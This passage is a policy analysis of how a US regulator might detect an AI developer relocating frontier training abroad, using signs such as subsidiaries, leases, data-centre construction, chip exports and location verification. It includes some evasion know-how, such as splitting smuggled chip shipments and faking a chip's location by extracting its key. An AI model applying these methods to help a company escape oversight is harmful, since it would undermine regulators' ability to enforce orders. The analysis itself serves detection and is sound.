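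Employees in California have several legal protections, but these are poorly suited to reporting a relocation. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would leave out many of the engineers and lawyers who would know about a move. Large developers must also give the covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

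An older California law protects all employees who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected securities fraud. An employee who believed that their company was hiding a major relocation from investors might qualify for the federal protection.

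Preparing to train abroad is generally legal until a pause, a licensing rule or an export order forbids it. An engineer who tells the government about a lawful plan is disclosing a business secret and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, without the protection given to people who report crimes. The law therefore protects the engineer best after an order takes effect, when the regulator may have only weeks left to act. To get earlier reports, a government could require developers to declare large foreign training plans, so that concealing one would be a violation.

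Leaks can also come from a country trying to attract the developer. Officials there have to discuss sites, visas and money with one another, and they have less reason to fear the developer's home regulator. In the spring of 2026, such a leak revealed that the British government was courting Anthropic.

### The UK's approach to Anthropic

A dispute with the US military gave Anthropic a plausible motive to reduce its dependence on the United States. The company refused to let the military use Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to stop military suppliers from doing any business with it. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called the second threat a death sentence for a company that depends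 on suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia. The Pentagon later applied the label, but a judge temporarily blocked it.

In April the Financial Times reported that British officials wanted to take advantage of the dispute. National Technology's *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* says their proposals ranged from a larger London office to listing Anthropic's shares in both Britain and the US. The prime minister's office supported the plan, and officials meant to present it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when he visited in late May. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had already written to Amodei to offer the city as a base. The US government could therefore have learned of the planned meeting from the press at least several weeks in advance.

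The dispute gave an American regulator a reason to watch Anthropic more closely. The British offer added very little evidence that Anthropic wanted to leave, because the British government had the same reason to make it either way. One person familiar with the discussions described the dual listing as "the dream" but unlikely, and Peter Kyle, the business secretary, said the aim was to attract talent.

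The proposals also did not include what a relocated training run needs. A second listing would have made it easier for British investors to buy the shares, but it would not have moved any chips. A larger office could have held a training team, but Anthropic already had about 60 researchers in Britain, probably enough to manage a run remotely if they had the right skills.

Suppose the regulator thought the dispute had raised the chance of a move from 1% to 3%. If the British offer had a likelihood ratio of 1 and a bigger office one of 1.2 (both guesses), the estimate would rise only to 3.6%, which might justify a telephone call to the company.

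Anthropic did expand in London, choosing an office for up to 800 people, roughly four times its staff there at the time, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* quotes Pip White, who runs part of Anthropic's European business, attributing the choice to British customers and AI talent. Officials' efforts to attract the company may also have helped. But OpenAI was also expanding in London, which it planned to make its largest research centre outside the United States, even though it had just signed a contract with the Pentagon and so had no similar reason to flee.

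Little came of the rest of the plan. When Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq in October, it was still a Delaware company with a San Francisco address, and the cover of its prospectus named no British exchange. In May, around the time of Amodei's planned visit, it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 in Tennessee. That contract was better evidence of where Anthropic intended to train than anything in the British proposals. A regulator that had treated the London office as the start of a relocation would have raised a false alarm.

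### Threats to leave

Developers sometimes say publicly that they might leave a jurisdiction. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In September 2023 OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. Altman had threatened to withdraw a service from European customers. OpenAI was not training its main models in Europe, so it had no training to move.

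OpenAI's dispute with California was closer to a threat of relocation. While the attorney general examined its restructuring, the company spent months arguing that it was central to the state's economy, which Asianet Newsable describes as a subtle hint that jobs and capital might leave. Altman later assured the attorney general that OpenAI would not leave the state or sue, even if he blocked the restructuring. The attorney general had been ready to sue, but dropped the idea after the company accepted several conditions.

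Both episodes look like bargaining. A threat to leave can win concessions only if officials hear it, whereas a developer that has decided to evade an order benefits from keeping quiet. Redwood Research also notes that AI companies have used the prospect of relocation to resist regulation, and argues that this won't work if the US government can stop them. A developer that accepted this argument would have even less reason to announce a real plan.

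Some companies will threaten to leave before they have decided to, and rejecting their demands could lead them to go. The regulator can learn from a threat which rule the developer objects to, and so when to look for a contract or a transfer of staff. But a threat is probably little evidence that a move is already under way, because a developer that isn't moving is about as likely to make one.

### Estimates for each sign

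The table gives rough estimates based on these cases and filing deadlines. The lead times apply if a developer rents a running cluster and needs a few months to negotiate for it. They would be longer if the developer had to build a site. The base rates are guesses for a single year.

A subsidiary formed at a random point in the year takes about eight months on average to appear in an annual report. If the subsidiary appeared on the foreign register three months before the run, a regulator relying on the annual report would have a T − D of 3 − 8 = −5 months, before counting the time needed to respond. A regulator that checked the register each week would have almost the full three months, but would still have to work out why the company existed.

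| Sign | Lead time (T) | Detection delay (D) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New foreign subsidiary | 0–3 months | Days from an open register; 2–14 months from a US annual report | About 75% |
| Rights to models or training code moved abroad | 1–6 months | 4–21 months through tax returns | 10–20% |
| Proposal to move a listed parent company abroad | 3–9 months | Days | Under 1% |
| Large cash transfer to a foreign unit | 0–3 months | Up to 5 months through quarterly reports | 30–50% |
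| Listed company's report of major closures at home | 1–6 months | Four business days | 5–10% |
| Foreign sales hiring or a larger office | No dependable lead time | Days to weeks | Over 90% |
| Advertisements for on-site training engineers abroad | 3–6 months | Days to weeks | 10–20% |
| Several members of a training team move abroad | 2–8 weeks | Weeks to months | Under 5% |
| Insider's report of a planned move | Up to 6 months | From days to never, depending on who knows | About 5%, from mistaken reports |
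| Foreign government's offer to a developer | No dependable lead time | Weeks, if it leaks | Over 50% during a public dispute at home |
| Public threat to leave | No dependable lead time | None | 20–30% when a strict new rule is pending |

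## How early do foreign compute contracts and construction show?

A developer that has set up a foreign company and sent engineers abroad still needs a cluster to train on. If it builds one, satellites can photograph the work for a year or more before any chips start running. If it rents one, the only early sign may be a contract that few people have read.

### From bare land to a working cluster

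To build a new data centre, the AI developer or a specialist landlord first secures a plot and asks a power company for a connection. The time from buying the land to finishing the data centre can be more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

Land deals and power requests give the earliest warning, but many of the planned projects are never built. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large electricity users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 gigawatts as phantom data-centre demand. Speculative requests slowed after Texas introduced a study fee of at least $100,000 and asked applicants to prove they controlled the site. A power request is better evidence of a real project in a country where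 applying is expensive.

Permits usually come next. Most data centres need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the applications often include the address, the owner, the number of buildings and enough detail about the generators to estimate the site's power. Many American local governments put these documents online. Practice varies widely abroad, so a US regulator may have much less to read about a foreign site.

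Permit disputes can delay construction by years. The builders of a planned Oracle campus in New Mexico applied in November 2025 to run it on gas turbines. The state ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments, and Oracle switched the plan to fuel cells. The campus still needed a new gas pipeline, which had to undergo a full federal review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029 instead of 2027.

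Workers first clear the ground, lay foundations, and put up a steel frame, roof and walls. Outside the building they install cooling equipment for the chips and a substation, which converts high-voltage electricity to a level the site can use. The chips go in near the end because they are expensive to leave idle. Large sites usually open one building at a time, so a training run could start long before the whole site is finished.

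### How long construction takes

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work, or from local permits. It counts a site as operating once documents show that it is drawing power or images show a finished building with cooling and power equipment. If it knows only when the roof was finished, it adds 150 days for installing the racks and connecting the network, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. A finished roof therefore gives about five months' warning before the site starts operating.

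Large US sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, its second large site in Memphis. A relocated run could need far less power, about 40 megawatts in the earlier example, so the date a site first operates matters more than the date it reaches a gigawatt. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's latest summary.

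Two other estimates are similar. Sightline Climate, a data firm cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*, by the satellite-analysis firm SynMax, reports that half of the projects it examined that were originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, at least 15 months before they were due. Ground clearing at an ordinary new site therefore gives a lead time of roughly 12 to 24 months.

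xAI built its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, much faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites a reported construction time of 122 days, although xAI had heard that the job would take two years. The company used a disused factory, so it didn't have to clear land or put up a main building.

xAI also avoided waiting for a full grid connection. In July 2024 the local utility published an image of the site that marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and a future one of 150 megawatts. Colossus 1 opened the next month, with gas turbines to make up the shortfall. A regulator that expected training to wait for the new substation would have predicted too late a start. Permits were also an unreliable guide. An aerial survey in 2025 found 35 turbines at the site when xAI had been offered permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale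 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

A developer that copied this approach abroad would leave a lead time of about four months. If the regulator took one month to find the site and three to act, W would be 4 − 1 − 3 = 0. But few builders are likely to match xAI's speed. In March 2025 a builder in New Jersey planned to take four months to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a site for the cloud company Nebius. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that delivery took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

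### What satellite images show

Free satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper commercial images, which are available less often.

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue because it is large and has to be outdoors. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation near the same building, then estimates the site's power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units. For a Google building in Omaha, its estimate of about 210 megawatts almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. The method is harder to apply to Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious outdoor fans but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

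The features that identify a data centre appear late in construction. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, images from May 2024 show two fenced construction yards. Five months later Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, announced that it was building a 100-megawatt data centre there. An analyst who saw the yards in May could not have told what they were for. Cooling units would have identified the site as a data centre, but builders sometimes install them only weeks before a site opens. At the New Jersey site, the builder was putting the first cooling units on the roof in September 2025 and delivered the first 25 megawatts around October.

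Analysts get around this problem by starting with a tip. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then looks for them in images. When its researchers learned that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A regulator could check a rumour about a foreign site the same way.

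Without a tip, a regulator might not detect a site until most of the construction period had passed. In early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are American. SynMax checks 886 data-centre campuses every week, according to its *How accurate is our data center forecasting*, but a regulator would still need to know which of them mattered.

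A developer could also try to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed clusters equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is within that range. But renting space in a publicly known data centre would be simpler. According to Epoch AI, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, can supply 473 megawatts to computing equipment, and the 40-megawatt run would use less than a tenth of that.

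Satellite images don't show who is renting the chips or whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Data center landlords often keep their contracts with AI developers secret. Electricity use may help identify training, because demand from users tends to rise and fall during the day while a training run continues through the night. But the local power company would see that pattern only after training had started.

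### Late projects and unreliable dates

Builders' announcements are often too optimistic. Khazna first said its Ajman data centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to complete the first phase in December 2026. That April it also announced that the steel structures were complete, although an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

Many American projects have slipped too. In April 2026 the Financial Times used SynMax's images to report that about 40% of US data-centre projects due that year were likely to be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes a ten-building campus that Oracle was building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The campus was due in the second half of 2026, but in early April only six plots had been cleared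 and one showed signs of building work. OpenAI and Oracle said the project was on schedule.

SynMax also found that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not started construction, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Some could still finish on time, because a project that started in April 2026 and took 12 to 18 months would be done between April and October 2027.

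Knuhtsen and colleagues think reports of widespread delays are exaggerated. They were responding to a different claim, based on Sightline Climate's data, that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. They argue that such counts include many speculative projects that were never going to open on time. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. SynMax and Knuhtsen's firm, SemiAnalysis, both sell forecasts, so each has an interest in showing that other people's dates are wrong. The two firms' findings are compatible if the late projects are mostly those with unrealistic dates.

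A regulator should therefore treat an announced opening date as uncertain without assuming that it will slip. Even if 40% of projects are more than three months late, most are not, and SynMax found that several were ahead of public expectations. Images are more reliable for ruling out an early start, because even a builder as fast as xAI would probably need at least four months to get a cluster running on an empty field.

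Delays in building data centres at home also give developers an innocent reason to look for compute elsewhere. Google agreed to pay about $30 billion to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, and SynMax interprets the deal as a way to avoid waiting for new data centres.

### Renting a cluster that is already running

Leasing computing power avoids nearly all the visible work of buying chips and building data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how developers once needed to rent only small amounts of computing power, then had to buy tens of thousands of chips, and now need new data centres to keep growing, with each step taking longer than the last. But a developer that wants to move one moderately sized training run can go back to renting.

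After signing, the developer has to test the network, copy its files and adapt its code to the new machines, which might take only weeks. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it expected to have the capacity within the month. If a developer signed a similar lease abroad four weeks before a run, and the regulator learned of it that day but needed three months to act, W would be 1 − 0 − 3 = −2 months. The regulator's order would take effect when a three-month run was two-thirds complete.

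The negotiation gives earlier warning, but only the two companies, their lawyers and perhaps their banks know about it. A listed developer could probably treat the lease as ordinary business and avoid filing a Form 8-K. The landlord's other customers might find out first, because a running cluster usually has users whom the landlord would have to move before giving the whole cluster to someone else. If their contracts required 90 days' notice, as SpaceX's contract with Anthropic does, they might learn about three months before the new tenant arrived that they had to leave.

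A developer can also have leased foreign chips long before it decides to move training offshore. If it switched those chips from serving customers to training, there would be no new contract to find, so the lead time could be only days.

### Contract terms that point to training

Training and serving customers place different demands on a cluster, so the lease terms can offer clues about what the cluster is for. Developers and landlords don't normally publish these terms, so a regulator would have to get them from one or the other.

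A developer planning a large training run usually wants all its chips in one contiguous block. To serve customers, it can run many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips, with the groups in different buildings or countries. A contract for 30,000 chips in one hall therefore suggests training more strongly than a contract for the same number spread across six cities.

The network is a better sign of training than the number of chips. Training needs fast connections between all the racks, whereas serving mainly needs them within each group of chips that runs a copy of the model. A contract that guarantees high speeds across the entire cluster is therefore evidence of training, though not conclusive, because a landlord may install a fast network everywhere to attract both kinds of customer.

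Sole use of a cluster keeps other customers' work from slowing a training run and makes the model easier to protect. Banks and governments also ask for sole use for security reasons, so it is weak evidence of a planned training run by itself. An early start date for all the chips is stronger evidence, because a training team may want them all on the same day, while a company serving customers can add chips as demand grows. A developer that pays extra for immediate delivery has some reason to hurry, which could be a coming pause or a rival's new model.

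A data center's remote location is weak evidence that it is meant for training, because distance adds little delay to a chatbot's answers. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

A developer adding foreign training capacity while still training at home would ask for the same terms, so cancelled domestic capacity is better evidence of relocation. In the earlier example, a large foreign training contract had a likelihood ratio of 5, which raised a starting estimate of 1% to 4.8%. Suppose that, among developers with such a contract, 40% of those preparing to relocate also cancel a similar amount of capacity at home, compared with 5% of the others. The cancellation then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the estimate from 4.8% to 29%.

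The regulator should then check why the developer cancelled. If satellite images show that the domestic site is a year behind schedule, the developer may have needed a working cluster sooner, but that explanation is much weaker if the site is nearly finished. Images of the domestic site could therefore be more useful than images of the foreign cluster, which may look the same before and after the lease.

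A developer that moves only its next training run might not cancel anything. On the figures above, finding no cancellation would lower the estimate from 4.8% to about 3%, so it should reassure a regulator only slightly.

### Stargate UAE

A very large foreign project can become public months before its first capacity is due. On 15 May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, with partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. This phase was planned to have one gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

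An even earlier hint came in late 2024, when the news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed building data centres with the UAE, then turned to domestic sites after officials in Washington raised concerns. A regulator that dropped the matter then would have been surprised when the UAE plans resurfaced six months later.

Outside analysts also found the site well before it was due to open. Epoch AI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had located and analysed the site. In September 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), still described the location as not publicly known, which suggests that information can be available for months before it reaches the people who need it.

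The same report revealed the redesign that will spread later phases across the country. Two people familiar with the plans expected the first phase to continue with extra protection against air attack. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the schedule. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected opening year for the first 200 megawatts, as did a press release carried by IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) on 17 November. If the first phase opens at the end of December, the public will have had more than 19 months' notice.

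The project's stated purpose is to serve customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that American cloud companies will use the campus to offer services to people within 2,000 miles, and that its computing power is reserved for those companies and other approved cloud providers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models.

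But the site could be large enough for training. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, 200 megawatts would run about 140,000 chips, nearly five times the number needed for the three-month run in the earlier example. The construction gave the US government ample warning of a large foreign cluster, but almost no evidence that any developer meant to leave. After the site opens, OpenAI could decide to train there with only weeks of warning, or less if its contract already allows training there.

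### How much foreign capacity US developers already have

A new foreign contract is more informative if the developer has little capacity abroad. No complete public breakdown of foreign capacity by developer exists, partly because many developers rent capacity and keep the details secret. The available data suggest that most of the largest clusters are still in the United States. The five AI data centres with the most computing power in Epoch AI's database are all there, and the five with the most electrical capacity include only one foreign site, DayOne Nusajaya.

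Smaller foreign sites are common, and companies are building more. At the end of September 2025, companies around the world were building more than 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, about three-quarters of it in the United States (Arnold, 2026, *AI data center build advances at full speed*). That leaves nearly 6 gigawatts elsewhere, about 150 times the power of the 40-megawatt run. Only some of that capacity will hold AI chips, and American developers will use only part of it.

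A new foreign data centre is almost no evidence that a developer with its own cloud business is moving training offshore, because these companies have long had data centres abroad. Amazon had at least two in the UAE and one in Bahrain before Iranian attacks damaged them in March 2026, and it had committed $5.3 billion to build at least three more in Saudi Arabia. Transformer also reported a $1.5 billion investment deal between Microsoft and G42 that included data centres, and a partnership between Google and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

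OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on other companies' data centres than Google and Microsoft do. OpenAI's most prominent foreign project, Stargate UAE, was not yet operating in mid-November. Anthropic's largest publicly identified sites are in Indiana and Tennessee. However, either company may be using foreign chips through a cloud provider without announcing it. A large foreign lease for training would be stronger evidence for OpenAI or Anthropic than for Google or Microsoft, because it would be less routine.

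### Lead times for a new site and for a lease

A regulator has a reasonable chance of acting before an ordinary new site opens. If ground clearing starts 15 months before the training run, and the regulator takes six months to find out what the site is for and three to act, it has six months to spare. For a lease, the regulator would usually have to learn of the negotiation, because the contract may be signed too late for it to act before the run.

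The estimates below draw on the construction times and contracts above. Each base rate is a guess at how many developers that aren't preparing to leave would show that sign in a given year, directly or through a landlord.

| Route | Sign | Lead time (T) | Detection delay (D) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | Land deal or power request abroad | 1–4 years | Months, if confidential | Over 50% |
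| New site | Ground clearing | 12–24 months | Weeks at a known site; months elsewhere | 30–50% |
| New site | Finished roof | About 5 months | Weeks at a known site | 30–50% |
| New site | Cooling units installed | 1–2 months | Weeks at a known site | 30–50% |
| New site | Rapid conversion of an existing building | About 4 months | Weeks to months | 5–10% |
| Lease | Negotiation for a running cluster | 2–4 months | Months or never, without a leak | Over 50% |
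| Lease | Signed contract for a running cluster, any purpose | 1–8 weeks | Days to months | 30–50% |
| Lease | Signed contract with terms that point to training | 1–8 weeks | Weeks to months, unless the regulator asks | About 10% |
| Lease | The same contract, plus similar capacity cancelled at home | 1–8 weeks | Weeks to months | Under 1% |
| Lease | Switch of chips already rented abroad to training | Days to weeks | Often only after the run starts | 5–10% |

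## Would shipments of AI chips give a move away?

A developer that leases a running cluster abroad doesn't ship any chips, so shipments can reveal only the two slower routes, moving chips already in use or filling a new site. The law also treats these routes differently from renting. The Commerce Department has long counted sending hardware out of the country as an export, but from 2009 it held that providing computing power over a network was outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule narrows that position, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in third countries.

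### Two flows of chips

Chips can reach a foreign cluster from an American data centre or straight from a factory in Asia. If a developer removes chips from an American data centre, the building's owner is the first to see the racks go, and US customs officers and export officials receive paperwork before the chips leave the country. Redwood Research notes that moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them.

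New chips may never enter the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and a server maker can ship finished racks directly from Asia to Malaysia or the Gulf. Customs officers in Taiwan and the destination country see the shipment, but nobody files a US export declaration. American export law still applies to many of these chips because it covers foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so the US government may have authority over a shipment it doesn't know about.

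The chipmaker is the best source of information about new chips. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory. Without access to private records, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but it could place only 15% of the total in specific buildings. The owner often rents its chips to others, so its order doesn't show which developer will use them.

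### The steps of a US export

An exporter first classifies the goods. Advanced AI chips generally fall under code 3A090 on the US control list, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The manufacturer usually supplies the code, so this step takes only hours and leaves nothing for a regulator to see.

The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also restores older requirements for several groups of countries, including China and the Gulf states, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter generally needs no licence to send the same chips to an ordinary customer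 in Britain or Japan.

Exporters can ship chips to the five newly restricted countries by reporting the shipment instead of applying for a licence, if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A US developer could therefore send chips to its own Malaysian subsidiary without waiting for approval. It would lose that option if it moved its parent company abroad, or if it used a nominally independent foreign company to escape an order at home.

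Where the exporter does need a licence, an executive order gives the reviewing departments 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the president. The count pauses while the applicant answers questions, and actual waits can be longer. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency. The November rule will add to the queue. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales for an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia, said the extra checks were time-consuming but their effect on business was still "to be determined" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

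A licence application is the most useful warning sign a shipment can produce. The application goes directly to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so the regulator learns of it almost immediately if it is BIS or has access to BIS's files. The chips also can't lawfully leave until officials approve the application, so a slow decision delays the developer instead of using up the time the regulator has to act. This gives developers a good reason to choose a country to which they can ship chips without a licence.

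Exporters must electronically file the goods' description, value, weight, sender and recipient at least two hours before scheduled departure for air freight, or 24 hours before loading for a ship. The Census Bureau collects the filings, and customs officers and BIS can use them to enforce export law. A computer can flag a suspicious air shipment within two hours, but an official would hardly have time to investigate it. Exporters normally don't have to file for shipments to Canada unless the goods need a licence, because the United States relies on Canadian import records for its statistics.

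Airlines and freight forwarders may know much earlier, because a developer moving hundreds of tonnes of equipment has to book aircraft days or weeks ahead. The carrier records each consignment on a waybill and a cargo manifest. Officials can inspect those records but don't routinely see a booking when the customer makes it. In the destination country, the importer makes a customs declaration, and clearance usually takes a few hours to a few days. The home regulator would learn of that declaration only from the destination's government.

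A rule change may not stop chips already on the way. The November rule, for example, gives qualifying shipments 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

### How many aircraft a move would need

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a common design for large clusters, holds 72 chips in a rack that weighs about 3,000 pounds, or 1.36 tonnes. For 100,000 chips, the calculation is

100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,390 racks

1,390 × 1.36 ≈ 1,890 tonnes

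1,890 ÷ 100 ≈ 19 flights, if each aircraft carries 100 tonnes.

A Boeing 777 freighter can carry about that weight. Its main deck has 27 pallet positions, so each would have to hold about three racks, which is possible. Crates, network switches and cooling equipment would add a few flights.

The three-month run in the earlier example needs much less. Each GB200 chip does roughly 2.5 times as much training work as an H100, so 12,000 of them could replace the 30,000 H100s. They would fill 167 racks weighing about 227 tonnes in total, enough to fit on three aircraft. Moving the H100s themselves, in eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, would take five aircraft.

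Someone watching an airport probably wouldn't notice three extra cargo flights. Memphis, home to FedEx's main hub and Colossus 1, handles about 10,000 tonnes of cargo on an average day, so the 227 tonnes would be about 2% of one day's traffic. The declared contents and the recipient reveal much more than the number of planes.

### What smuggling cases suggest

The developer has little reason to lie on the paperwork as long as exporting the chips is legal. Once an order forbids the export, the developer would have to smuggle them, and past smuggling cases become a better guide to how likely it is to succeed.

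A whole company would need to move millions of chips, but smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand, as Redwood Research notes. Many of the US Justice Department's cases are on that scale or smaller. In November 2025 the department charged four people over a scheme that had sent about 400 older Nvidia A100s to China. A month later it announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Defendants had exported or tried to export those chips between October 2024 and May 2025, so the public learned of the scheme at least six months after it ended, although investigators knew earlier.

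The 12,000 newer chips in the example above amount to only a few batches, and another case suggests that batches can add up to a larger total. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with diverting servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). If all of that had been spent on eight-chip servers at $350,000 each, it would have bought about 57,000 chips.

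Splitting a shipment makes each part less conspicuous but gives officials more chances to catch one. If they had an independent 10% chance of discovering each of five batches, they would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of discovering at least one. The developer also has to wait for the last batch it needs, so discovering the first could give officials months of warning.

Smuggling new chips to a foreign site is easier to conceal than smuggling out a cluster that is already running. Smugglers usually buy new chips through front companies that pose as ordinary customers, but a developer that removes chips from a working American data centre has to explain their absence to a landlord, lenders and its own engineers.

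### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could show that a chip has moved even if the paperwork is false. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a private key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. If a chip that was meant to be in northern Indiana were actually in Abu Dhabi, about 11,700 kilometres from a server in Chicago, its reply would take at least 78 milliseconds. Nobody could hide the move by making the chip reply faster.

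A chip could appear farther from a server than it is because it delayed its reply or because the network was congested. A slow reply therefore shows only that the chip might be far away. To confirm that the chip had reached the Gulf, the regulator would need a server there to receive a quick reply from it.

Location checks can show that a chip has left the country, but may not distinguish between neighbouring data centres. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so they would not reveal that a developer is renting a foreign cluster whose chips are where they should be.

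The most serious technical weakness is theft of the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that somebody who extracts it could fake the chip's location. A small computer left behind in Indiana could sign the server's messages while the real chip trained a model abroad. To move a whole cluster this way, a developer would have to extract the keys from thousands of chips without leaving evidence.

Chips that stop responding can also be a warning sign, because chips can't respond while unplugged and in transit. If several thousand in one building stopped responding on the same day, the regulator could ask why before the first export filing. Maintenance and power failures would cause many false alarms, but most of these outages would end within days.

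Nvidia has built a system of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The system combines server data with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use the system. Their location records feed into BIS audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

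The system would currently miss most relocations. It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than half the number in Colossus 1. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and didn't explain what would happen to a company that refused. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an H100 cluster can't produce them. The requirement also doesn't apply to American data centres, where chips being relocated would start out, or to Amazon's Trainium and Google's own chips.

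### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Members now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always becomes law. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

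In early December, negotiators had not yet settled the final text of the defense bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-export measures for the bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the prospects for chip controls generally, though the report didn't list the individual measures.

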